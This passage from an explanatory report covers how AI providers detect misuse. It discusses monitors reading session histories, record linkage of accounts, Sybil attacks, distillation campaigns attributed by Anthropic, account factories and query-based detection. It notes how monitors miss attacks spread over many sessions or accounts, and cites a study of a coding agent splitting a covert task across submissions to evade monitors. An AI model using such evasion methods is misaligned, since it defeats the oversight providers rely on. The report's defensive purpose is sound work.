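The model caught every attack in the original version when it read sessions one at a time, but it also raised false alarms in 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios. When it read the full history, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. Running out of context can't explain the misses, because the longest history filled less than 15% of the model's context window.

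The trade-off is clearer in the reworded version, where the full history revealed five of the 12 attacks that were invisible in single sessions but hid six that were still detectable from a single session. Azarafrooz attributes those six to dilution, since a few odd sessions in a long run of apparently authorized work can pass for noise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a similar result by Hills and colleagues (2026), who studied a coding agent that spread a covert task over several code submissions. Monitors that only received more history missed the task, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

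Filtering the messages first gave the best balance in both versions, but the sample is small. In the reworded version, filtering caught seven attacks that the full history missed and missed one that the full history caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz advises treating every figure as a rough indication. The filtered messages also came with a different prompt, which may explain part of the improvement. One company's models made all the judgements.

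The benchmark's headline score ranks the methods differently. It weights detection at 70%, combining the share of attacks caught with the share of harmless scenarios left alone, and the stability of the buffer at 30%. A stable buffer reduces computation because a model can reuse its earlier work on text that hasn't changed. On the original version, the filtered messages scored 0.926 on detection but 0.775 overall, while the full history scored 0.812 on detection and 0.868 overall. The full history has no buffer, so the benchmark gives it a perfect stability score by default, while the real buffer scored 0.444, which makes the detection scores the fairer comparison.

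The benchmark also provides little evidence about whether an alarm would come early enough, which a provider needs to know. Its recall measure is supposed to count only attacks caught before the harmful act, but it equals the plain detection rate in every row. The model gave one verdict per scenario and read the filtered messages in order of suspicion instead of time. In the single-transcript tests of *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the median useful window for an alarm in a split-up task was only ten messages.

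### How long must a monitor keep evidence?

A monitor's memory can be limited by how many entries it holds or how long it keeps them. The message counts in Azarafrooz's benchmark suggest that the memory limit had no effect on the attack scenarios, although Azarafrooz presents the benchmark as a test of limited memory. No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so a buffer with room for 50 could not have overflowed. The gain in recall must have come from the filter, the order of the messages or the prompt. The buffer also started empty in each scenario, so the results don't show how well evidence would survive weeks of other traffic.

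None of these experiments varied how long the monitor kept its evidence, but a rough calculation shows why the choice of unit matters. If the monitor keeps a rolling window of 30 requests and an attacker makes on average one harmful request in every 100, at random intervals, the window will contain two or more harmful requests only about 4% of the time. The monitor will therefore rarely have two harmful requests to compare.

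A buffer that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests retains a harmful request for longer, because it drops the request only after 30 higher-scoring ones have arrived. If 1% of harmless requests score higher, this takes about 3,000 requests. That is two months for a person who sends 50 requests a day, but about seven hours for a cluster or shared account that receives 10,000 a day. A larger unit therefore needs a larger buffer, or a better score, to keep harmful requests for the same length of time.

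The clustering monitor has a separate buffer for each cluster, which spreads the load. But Brown and colleagues found that its total memory grew in proportion to the number of clusters, and their published algorithm has no rule for deleting old entries. The red-teamers also found that ambiguous entries caused false alarms when they were kept too long, so keeping everything would not be ideal even with unlimited storage. A provider has to choose a retention period long enough to catch slow campaigns but short enough that old, doubtful evidence doesn't count against new users.

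## Which signals show that several accounts belong to one actor?

A provider can group requests by similarity without knowing who sent them, but to total one actor's activity or close all of that actor's accounts, it must know which accounts belong to that actor. A single shared trace, such as a payment card or a network address, is rarely enough to establish this, so the provider needs a way to weigh several together. Statisticians developed the standard method in the 1960s to find records of the same person in different files.

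### How much each shared trace counts

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) compares two records field by field. For each field it uses m, the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. The ratio m/u measures how strongly an agreement favours a link. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to the record-linkage program Splink, describes u as a measure of coincidence. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time but the same surname less than 1% of the time, so a shared surname is much better evidence.

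The guide describes m as mostly a measure of data quality, since typing errors and house moves make one person's records disagree. When the owner of several accounts wants to hide, m also depends on how careful the owner is.

Fellegi and Sunter stated their rule in terms of error rates. Bayes' theorem gives a related version that starts from the odds of a link before anyone looks at the evidence, and multiplies them by m/u for each field that agrees. Here is an example with invented numbers:

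1. Two accounts picked at random have odds of 1 to 100,000 of sharing an actor.
2. They use the same payment method. This happens in 10% of pairs with one actor and in 1 in 100,000 pairs with different actors, so it multiplies the odds by 10,000. They are now 1 to 10.
3. They signed up almost simultaneously. This happens in 10% of pairs with one actor and 0.2% of other pairs, so it multiplies the odds by 50. They are now 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

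Neither signal alone would have been enough to show that the accounts belong to one actor. With only the payment method, they would probably belong to different actors, and with only the sign-up times, the odds of a single actor would be 1 to 2,000.

A mismatch between two accounts is also evidence, but it doesn't carry the same weight as a match. In the example, 90% of account pairs run by one actor use different payment methods, as do nearly all other pairs, so a mismatch lowers the odds of a shared actor by only a tenth. An actor who uses a new card for every account therefore avoids strong evidence of a link without creating much evidence against one.

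Fellegi and Sunter classify each pair as a link, a non-link or a possible link, which a person then checks. Their rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for chosen rates of false links and missed links. They warn that a method is of doubtful use if it sends many pairs to manual checking. Pairs with odds of 5 to 1 in favor of a link would probably belong among the possible links, because one in six of them would be wrong if linked.

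A provider can estimate u from its ordinary customers, since almost all pairs of accounts are unrelated. Estimating m is harder because the known examples come from actors the provider has already caught, who were probably more careless than the ones it missed.

### When two signals share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent both among pairs of accounts that share an actor and among pairs that don't. Real signals are often correlated. For example, Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, notes that two strangers with the same first name are more likely to have the same surname, because both names vary by ethnicity.

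Payment and sign-up time can have a common cause of this kind. For example, a training course might pay for all its participants with one card and have them register during the same lesson. Because of such cases, 5% of the unrelated accounts that share a payment method might have signed up almost simultaneously, instead of 0.2%. The sign-up times then multiply the odds by 2 (10% divided by 5%) instead of 50. The final odds are 1 to 5 instead of 5 to 1, so the two accounts probably belong to different actors.

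Adding more signals can make this worse. If a provider counts both a shared network address and the city it inferred from that address, it counts one fact twice. Fellegi and Sunter's solution is to group related fields, such as the parts of a postal address, and assume independence only between groups. A provider could do the same with a card number, billing address and cardholder's name. It would then need to know how often unrelated accounts share each combination, which takes much more data than estimating each rate separately.

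### The main signals and their innocent causes

| Signal | What makes it strong | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | A new card takes effort to get and usually has one holder | An employer, school or reseller pays for many people |
| Network address | Few other accounts ever use it | A mobile network or a virtual private network (VPN) puts many users behind it |
| Device | A rare combination of hardware, software and settings recurs | People share a computer, or an office buys identical laptops |
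| Request metadata (details sent along with the prompt) | A client program adds a name or label that the actor forgot to remove | Many customers run the same program with its default settings |
| Timing | Accounts start, pause and stop together for weeks | Customers have the same working hours, deadlines or scheduled jobs |
| Prompt template | Long and unusual wording recurs, perhaps with the same mistakes | People copy a published template or use the same app |

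A matching detail is stronger evidence that accounts belong to one actor when fewer accounts share it. In Fellegi and Sunter's calculation, agreement on a rare surname gets a higher weight than agreement on a common one. Similarly, a payment card used by two accounts is better evidence of a single actor than a card used by 200.

Payment details show who opened an account, while addresses, timing and prompts show who is using it. These can be different people, as with the hacktivist who used stolen keys.

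Many unrelated accounts can share a network address for innocent reasons. Giotsas and Fayed (2025), in *One IP address, many users*, studied address sharing at Cloudflare, which carries and protects website traffic. IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one address, a method called carrier-grade network address translation. The subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

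Cloudflare's customers limited the request rate of carrier-shared addresses three times as often as that of other addresses, even though automated programs sent a similar or smaller share of their requests. The median share was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for others, and the mean was 7% against 13.1%. Giotsas and Fayed suggest that when more users share an address, legitimate traffic has more chances to trigger a rule. Networks in Africa and parts of Asia are affected more because they have fewer addresses per user and rely more on sharing.

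A provider can reduce the problem by estimating how many people use an address before it treats a match as evidence. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier on more than 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies (services that forward traffic for others), and nearly 900,000 ordinary ones. The classifier relies mainly on the variety of software used and sites visited from an address, which is greater when thousands of unrelated people share it. It classified 98% of test addresses correctly, and most of its mistakes were VPN or proxy addresses that it labeled carrier-shared. Those mistakes matter for linking accounts because actors who want to hide often use proxies.

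### What Anthropic says linked accounts to three companies

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) shows how a provider combines these signals. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. It attributes each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based on matching network addresses, request metadata, signs of common infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors.

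Some of this evidence links accounts to one another without identifying the actor behind them. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic describes synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. These signals could show that one operator ran the accounts, but not which company it was. To identify DeepSeek, Anthropic cites request metadata that it traced to specific researchers at the company.

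Moonshot's alleged campaign was harder to recognize as a single operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types. Anthropic says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A specific match would be strong evidence, since few innocent customers would send such details. But Anthropic doesn't say which details matched or how many accounts had them.

The evidence against MiniMax includes request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many legitimate customers also switch quickly to a new model, so the switch suggests a single actor only if the accounts moved more uniformly than ordinary ones.

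In one example from Anthropic, a prompt asks for an expert data analyst who combines "statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". A single request like this is unremarkable, but the company looks for variations arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The coordination matters because a popular app could also send one template for thousands of unrelated customers.

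Anthropic's post lists types of evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how rare the matches were or whether the signals were independent. Reports from partners would be especially useful if the partners had their own payment or identity data, and less so if Anthropic and a partner had merely seen traffic from the same proxy service.

### Accounts that act in step

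Much of the work on timing comes from social networks, where sellers of fake popularity need many accounts to do the same thing by a deadline. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system Facebook used to find such accounts from their "likes" of public pages. It looks for groups of at least n accounts that liked the same m or more pages, with the group's likes for each page falling within a short time window. The windows for different pages can be weeks apart. A large group is very unlikely to keep liking the same pages at the same times by chance, though two strangers may easily like one page in the same hour.

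The rule limits what a group can do even if each member stays within the limits for individuals. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give example settings of 20 accounts, five pages and a one-week window. With these settings, an actor with 1,000 accounts who used all of them on the first few pages could add only about three likes a day to each further page without being detected.

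A year later, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, works in three steps:

1. It counts two actions by different accounts as a match if they involve the same network address or the same target, such as a page, and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour.
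2. It divides the number of matched actions by the total number of distinct actions of the two accounts, over about a week. If the result is high enough, it links the accounts.
3. It puts all accounts connected by links, directly or through other accounts, into one group.

Comparing only accounts with a common address or target also keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A service with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, and Facebook had more than 600 million daily users. Fellegi and Sunter had proposed the same shortcut, which they call blocking. The drawback is that the system never compares accounts in different blocks, so it can't link them directly.

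In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts were malicious in each of the five applications. At least 70% of the accounts in each application had escaped Facebook's existing defences, although two of the applications had no earlier system for comparison.

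Synchronized timing can show that someone directed the actions of several accounts, but not that this person opened the accounts. When Facebook staff investigated 22 groups of accounts that CopyCatch had found, all 22 involved deceit, but only five consisted of fake accounts. In 13 others, malicious browser extensions had produced the likes, probably without the knowledge of the real people who owned the accounts. Cao and colleagues report that attackers had taken over about 64% of the accounts that installed rogue apps, either through malware or by tricking their owners.

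Anthropic has since cited coordinated timing in its case against DeepSeek and says it has built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. The method needs adjusting because model requests have no public page as a common target, so a provider would have to use a shared address, prompt template or narrow task instead. Software also sends requests around the clock, so any two busy accounts behind one address could match on almost every request within a one-hour window. Shared pauses and changes of pace would probably be more informative than simultaneous requests.

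SynchroTrap also discards groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because Facebook's staff found that nearly all members of larger groups were malicious. An AI provider that copied that setting would miss smaller actors, such as the person in Bangladesh with 29 accounts.

### How a few false links create one huge group

SynchroTrap's third step assumes that if accounts A and B belong to the same actor, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. This holds when both pairs really do share an actor, but some of the inferred links between accounts are wrong, and a single wrong link can merge two unrelated groups of accounts into one.

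Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, and its linking method wrongly joins any two unrelated accounts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Each account has 99,999 possible partners, so even this low error rate gives it about one false link on average. If the false links fall at random, a giant group of linked accounts begins to form at that average.

The size of the giant group follows from a short equation. Let S be the share of accounts inside it and c the average number of false links per account. An account stays outside only if none of its links leads into the group, and the probability of that is e^(−cS). The share outside is also 1 − S, so

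1 − S = e^(−cS).

If c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. If c is 2, S is about 0.80.

| False-link rate per pair | False links per account | Largest false group among 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | A few dozen accounts |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Around 2,000 accounts |
| 1.5 in 100,000 | 1.5 | About 58,000 accounts |
| 2 in 100,000 | 2 | About 80,000 accounts |

The change is sudden, so a provider that loosens its rule slightly to find more links may lose nearly all of its useful groups. A rule that works well on a small service can also fail as the service grows, because the giant group forms at a lower false-link rate when there are more accounts. With 10 million accounts, it begins to form at a rate of 1 in 10 million per pair.

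In practice, false links are clustered rather than random. Participants in a training course all link to one another through the same card, so most of their links stay inside one small group and do less to connect it with others. But different signals can connect such groups. One participant may share a mobile address with thousands of strangers, some of whom share office laptops with their colleagues. A single address can also create a very large group directly. Cao and colleagues found addresses that more than 100,000 Facebook users used in a day.

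Researchers who trace Bitcoin payments have run into the same problem. A Bitcoin user can hold many addresses, which work somewhat like numbered accounts, and analysts try to group them by owner. A payment often sends leftover money back to the sender at a new address. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) describes a model trained to recognize these new addresses, and reports that merging on its predictions, even with a probability threshold of 0.99, produced one group of 223.9 million addresses that absorbed 113 of 273 already labeled groups.

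### Stopping the chain

The common remedies all require more than a single chain of links to group two accounts. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes center clustering, which gives each group a central record and admits only records that link to it directly. Markov clustering simulates random walks along the links and separates regions that the walks rarely cross between. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) reviews correlation clustering, which also uses evidence against links and aims for the grouping with the most links inside groups and the most non-links between them. Finding the best one is too slow for large datasets, so people use approximations.

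Another remedy is to check each merger separately. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) first builds small groups. When a link connects two groups, it takes up to three typical records from each and compares every pair across the groups. If any pair scores too low or breaks a fixed rule, the groups stay apart. For accounts, such a rule might block merging the accounts of two companies whose identities the provider has verified.

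In Bitcoin data, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) found that large groups of addresses usually grow by absorbing small ones and rarely merge with each other. A merger of two large groups of accounts may therefore be a sign of a false link. An AI provider could send such mergers to an investigator and approve small ones automatically.

These checks also break up some real groups. In the payment example, only 10% of pairs of accounts belonging to the same actor share a payment method. An actor's first and second accounts might share a card, and the second and third might share a device, while the first and third share nothing. Center clustering would keep all three together only if the second account were the center. The merger check could also reject a correct link, because it requires every comparison to score well enough.

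### Measuring the quality of links

Researchers usually evaluate account-linking methods on pairs of accounts. Pairwise precision is the share of linked pairs that belong to one actor, and pairwise recall is the share of same-actor pairs that the method linked. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy is useless here because almost all pairs belong to different actors, so a method that linked nothing would be right about almost every pair.

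In the earlier case, one actor has 20 accounts, which form 190 pairs. If the provider finds them as two separate groups of ten, it correctly links 90 of those pairs. Precision is 100%, recall is 47% and the F1 score is 0.64. If it finds all 20 but merges them with 46 innocent, unrelated accounts, recall is 100%, but the group contains 2,145 pairs, so precision falls to about 9% and the F1 score to 0.16.

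A grouping with a higher F1 score can therefore be worse for detection. In the calculation with 60 harmful actions, the group with 46 innocent accounts still had about an even chance of raising an alarm, and a group of ten accounts would have had a lower chance. A provider that plans to ban every account in a group should care much more about precision than one that only wants to choose which transcripts to read.

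Clean test data can hide the weaknesses of a linking method. On a small, clean set of restaurant records, all three grouping methods in *Entity Resolution in Practice* had perfect F1 scores, including the one that simply follows every chain of links. For accounts, the true owners are usually unknown, so investigators can check a sample of the links a method made but have little idea how many it missed. SynchroTrap's 99% precision measures whether the accounts were malicious, not whether each group belonged to one actor. A provider could have staff open test accounts and measure how many of the links between them a method finds, but the resulting recall would apply only to actors who hide about as carefully as the staff did.

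## What happens when one actor runs thousands of accounts?

The more accounts an actor has, the less misuse it needs to commit through each one. Sybil accounts pose as separate users, but one actor runs them all. The number an actor can run depends mainly on the cost of each new account. The basic result on this problem comes from research on computer networks with no central operator.

### Douceur's argument

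In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considers peer-to-peer systems, where participants do work for one another, such as storing copies of files. Keeping a file on three computers protects it only if three different parties control them. But participants see only identities, such as cryptographic keys, and anyone can generate as many keys as they like.

Douceur's model is generous to the defender. Every message arrives, nobody can take over someone else's identity, and attackers have limited computing power. Without a trusted authority, a participant can still check identities in only two ways. It can set each identity a task that uses up a resource, such as solving a puzzle or storing a lot of data, or it can let identities that it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur proves that both have limits:

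1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass the test under ρ identities.
2. If the tests happen at different times, one attacker can pass under any number of identities, because the same resources are free again after each test.
3. If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a new one, attackers who control q identities can add as many more as they like.
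4. If honest participants don't coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can gain several identities. With 1,000 honest participants and three vouchers per newcomer, it can gain 333.

The checks would therefore work only if everyone had nearly equal resources and tested all identities at the same time, and if each newcomer needed more identities to vouch for it than there were attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

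An AI provider is in a better position because it decides who gets an account, but this helps only if it checks that different accounts belong to different actors. A sign-up form that asks for an email address or a card leaves much of that check to the email service or the bank. Douceur warns that apparently unrelated changes can undermine a system that relies on others in this way. For example, if an email service began giving away unlimited addresses, a provider's email check would lose most of its value.

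### What payments, deposits and identity checks change

Douceur's second limit applies to any one-time sign-up check that a customer can pass with something reusable. It doesn't apply to a payment, because the customer can't spend the same money twice. At $5 per account, 5,000 accounts cost $25,000.

A refundable deposit could be much larger than a fee without costing honest customers much. If the provider kept the deposit after a ban, an actor with 5,000 accounts would risk losing $250,000 at $50 per account. Douceur describes a similar test that ties up storage, in which the challenger keeps asking for new excerpts of the stored data so that the attacker can't free the space for another identity. But a customer whom the provider banned by mistake would lose money as well as access.

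The first limit still applies to both fees and deposits. A sum that a student can afford is trivial for a large company, and $250,000 probably wouldn't deter a company that trains its own AI models. Stolen cards weaken the deterrent further because somebody else pays.

Identity checks limit the number of accounts by the number of people rather than by the amount of money. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks. But in practice, someone has to check by hand or in person that nobody registers twice, which is expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities. According to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*, Anthropic now asks some new customers for a government-issued ID and a live selfie.

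Even a perfect identity check would establish only that each account belongs to a different person. A company with 5,000 employees could open 5,000 accounts under genuine identities, and the employees' ID cards would not show that one manager directs all the accounts. The provider would still need the linking signals from the previous section.

### How much traffic did each account carry?

The largest reported networks of Sybil accounts on AI services collected model outputs for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic described "hydra cluster" networks, in which a new account replaces each banned one. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

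In September, Anthropic attributed a much larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, involving more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic also accuses Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, of rotating through 273 accounts to extract and clean up Claude's reasoning. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond when CNBC asked about the accusations, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's report.

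Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives very different averages. The last column comes from Anthropic's rounded totals, so it is approximate.

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 280 |
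| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5.6 |

A check on each account's volume could have flagged the Alibaba accounts, which averaged 860 exchanges a day, or about one every 100 seconds around the clock. A threshold of 500 a day would catch that average but miss Zhipu's. Lowering it to 200 would catch both, but it would also flag many legitimate developers, because a coding agent can send dozens of requests for a single instruction.

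No usable threshold would catch the other two campaigns. Moonshot's accounts averaged about 56 requests each over the ten days. Adevărul's summary describes a few dozen questions per account as normal and thousands as a warning sign, so these accounts would have looked like light users' accounts.

The averages could overstate or understate an account's traffic. If a few accounts made most of the exchanges, a volume check could catch those few and miss the rest. The accounts may also have carried other traffic that Anthropic did not count, because the proxy networks served several customers. Zhipu's figure covers only the extraction. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same ten days, which would be about 1,100 per account per day if they all went through the 273 accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

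Adding up requests across linked accounts would make Alibaba's campaign unmistakable, but it would help less with Moonshot's. Moonshot's total of about 30,000 requests a day could plausibly come from one business customer, but it would be suspicious for that customer to use 5,380 accounts. A group-level monitor should therefore count the accounts in a group as well as their requests.

Anthropic doesn't say what linked the Alibaba accounts to one another. It reports that the operators added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, but it describes this prompt as the extraction method, not as the evidence that linked the accounts.

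The links Anthropic had found were also not enough to end the campaign. After it banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. Anthropic may or may not have already known about the second pool. A provider that didn't would have faced fragmentation again, now between pools instead of accounts.

### The price of an account and its value before a ban

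A volume check can be useful even when an actor stays below the threshold, because the actor needs more accounts to do so. An actor who wants 3 million exchanges a day needs 6,000 accounts if the daily limit is 500 per account, and 60,000 if it is 50.

Suppose an account costs c to open, makes r exchanges a day and lasts L days before a ban. It makes r × L exchanges in total, so opening accounts adds

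c / (r × L)

to the cost of each exchange. Here are the results for an invented price of $5 per account, using the average volumes from the four campaigns:

| Exchanges per account per day | Added cost if bans take 30 days | Added cost if bans take 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 860 | 0.02 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 280 | 0.06 cents | 1.8 cents |
| 13 | 1.3 cents | 38 cents |
| 5.6 | 3 cents | 89 cents |

An actor that spreads requests as thinly as Moonshot allegedly did spends about 150 times as much on accounts per exchange as one running them at Alibaba's peak rate. Quick bans alone do little against busy accounts, but combined with a low volume limit, they could make a large campaign expensive.

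The formula leaves out what the actor pays for the model itself, which may be very little. Poison Claude, a service that resells access to Claude, charges 5% to 15% of the official price, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). *Free tokens for sale*, by the identity-security company Okta, reports that the service attributes its low prices to bonus credits on accounts that it buys. In July 2026, Amazon's cloud service offered new customers $100 in credits, usable for AI models, and another $100 for completing certain activities.

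A reseller earns $5 to $15 from $100 of credit, or up to $30 if the account earns both bonuses, so the business is profitable only if an account costs less than that to open or buy. A cloud company could reduce the profit by making accounts more expensive to open or by giving new ones less credit. If it offered only $20 at first and the rest after a few months of ordinary use, a reseller would earn $1 to $3 from a new account.

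Defenders can also use resale prices as a rough measure of their success. If a new check makes fraudulent accounts harder to obtain, discounted access should become more expensive. Prices are noisy evidence, though, because a reseller can earn extra money from its customers' prompts, and some don't deliver what they sell. Anthropic describes one group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude, sent the requests to a different model and stole its customers' login details.

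A company that wants training data will probably pay much more than customers who go to a reseller for a discount. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so a developer there can't pay the official price instead. A fee that ruined the resale business might only reduce the size of a distillation campaign. According to Adevărul's summary, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, calls the problem very hard to stop completely but thinks slowing it down is worth the effort.

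### Account factories

Automation reduces the work of opening each account. Anthropic gives an example in its report on GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor who had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. The actor ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory", which opened accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, got them through identity verification and stored them for later operations. Anthropic does not say that the factory opened Claude accounts. To use AI models, the actor stole API keys from an AI vendor and switched to those.

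A stored account can be both verified and months old when the actor first uses it, which weakens two common reasons for trusting a customer. A thousand accounts opened in one afternoon may also start work in different weeks, and a provider that has deleted its sign-up records by then would lose the clearest sign that they belong together. Raising the price of new accounts has a limit too, because an actor who finds them too expensive may take over somebody else's, as with the stolen keys.

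Dekker (2026), in *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market*, analyzes an openly published program that creates free Amazon accounts in bulk. These accounts give access to Claude through Kiro, Amazon's programming tool. Each account has a small usage allowance, but the program pools them behind a single connection that works like one paid API key. Sellers in Chinese-language Telegram channels offer access through such accounts at 6% of Anthropic's official price. Posts there mentioned these accounts a few hundred times a month in spring 2026 and tens of thousands of times a month by midsummer, though these counts don't measure sales.

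Dekker's main lesson for defenders is that providers should treat device fingerprints as data that may be false, because the visitor's own computer supplies them. These fingerprints are the details about hardware, software and behaviour that a website collects to recognize automated sign-ups. Encryption can confirm that the data arrived unchanged, but not that a real browser produced it.

Dekker argues that the program's randomized fingerprints can help defenders catch an account factory. The program picks some values at random and others from fixed lists, whereas a real device's details depend on one another. Without having to trust any single fingerprint, a provider could look for combinations that almost never occur among real customers, or for values that recur too often across supposedly unrelated accounts.

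In the market that Dekker describes, a group of accounts can also have more than one actor behind it. "Farmers" create the accounts, relay operators pool them and sell access, and buyers send the requests. A fingerprint pattern shared at sign-up therefore tends to identify the farmer, not the relay operator or the buyer. If one farmer supplies several relays, grouping accounts by that pattern would merge the traffic of competing relays. The grouping is useful for closing fraudulent accounts but is poor evidence of who directed a particular campaign.

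### Switching between access routes

An actor can also spread accounts over several companies. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on this, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They list the models several of these companies allegedly used, with rough dates, but the advisory's attribution section does not give the underlying evidence.

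The agencies describe several routes to the same models. Operators can send requests directly to the developer, through a cloud company that hosts the model, or through an aggregator, which sells access to many models and may remove details about the user. Relays known as "transfer stations" hide the country a request comes from. When a provider blocks one route, the operators use "automated failover between pathways", in which software reroutes the traffic without human action. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that central systems also choose routes by availability and remaining quota, so traffic switches routes during normal operation as well as after bans.

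Linking accounts helps a company less when an actor spreads its activity across several companies. If an actor divides its harmful actions evenly among four companies, each company sees a quarter of them. In the statistical model from earlier, this halves the standardized score each company can reach, even if it perfectly links all the accounts the actor holds with it. A company that blocks a campaign may also see the traffic disappear and conclude that the campaign has ended, even if it has moved to another company.

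Some of the advisory's warning signs are visible on a single account, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately. These signs would be better for detecting busy accounts like those in the Alibaba campaign than accounts that make six requests a day. For campaigns spread over several routes, the agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare activity on their services. A sudden drop on one service and a matching rise on another could then be evidence that the two are linked, but each company would have to share enough customer information for the others to recognize the pattern.

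## Can linked accounts be found from their queries alone?

Shared cards, network addresses and devices link accounts only if the actor reuses them. If the actor doesn't, the provider still has the text of every request. In the preprint *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, tested whether that text can be used to find linked accounts. The preprint reports that a monitor reliably found a group of accounts asking about one unusual topic if the group made up a large share of the accounts monitored. Khilar found no usable method for groups as rare as they would be at a large provider.

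Khilar assumes that every way of linking the accounts other than by their queries has failed. That makes the problem harder than in MiniMax's alleged campaign, where Anthropic also had request metadata.

The test case is a distillation campaign spread over 50 accounts that together send about 1,640 queries a week. They average about 33 each, similar to ordinary accounts, so query volume doesn't distinguish them. The provider doesn't know which accounts take part, or how many. It wants an alarm in weeks with a campaign, false alarms in at most 1% of other weeks, and a short list of accounts for a person to review.

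The ordinary traffic comes from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each hashed (scrambled) network address as an account, which merges people who share an address and splits anyone who uses several. Khilar designed the monitor on 56 weeks of traffic from 2023 and 2024, then froze it and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

### From single queries to a suspicious group

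The monitor processes each week in five steps:

1. It turns each query into an embedding and combines an account's queries into a topic fingerprint. Each query contributes a set of small arrows whose directions depend on its position in topic space. Arrows from queries on one topic line up and add together, while arrows from scattered queries mostly cancel.
2. It subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would have produced, and rescales the result by its usual variation. This leaves the account's deviation from recent traffic.
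3. It compares the deviations of every pair of accounts and puts the results in a matrix with one row and one column per account.
4. It removes each account's own contribution by setting the diagonal, which compares each account with itself, to zero. It also subtracts the week's average deviation and scales all the deviations to the same length. Each remaining entry is the cosine of the angle between two accounts' deviations, which is near 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.
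5. It finds the strongest common pattern in the matrix, its leading eigenvector, and takes the fewest accounts that carry half of that pattern's weight. This is the most coherent group, and the monitor gives it a score.

The score compares how concentrated the group's queries are on a broad scale and on a narrow one:

T = log S(broad) − log S(narrow).

S is 1 for independent ordinary queries and higher for concentrated ones. A group therefore scores high if it keeps to one broad topic without sending many near-identical queries. The monitor raises an alarm if T exceeds nearly all the scores from past weeks.

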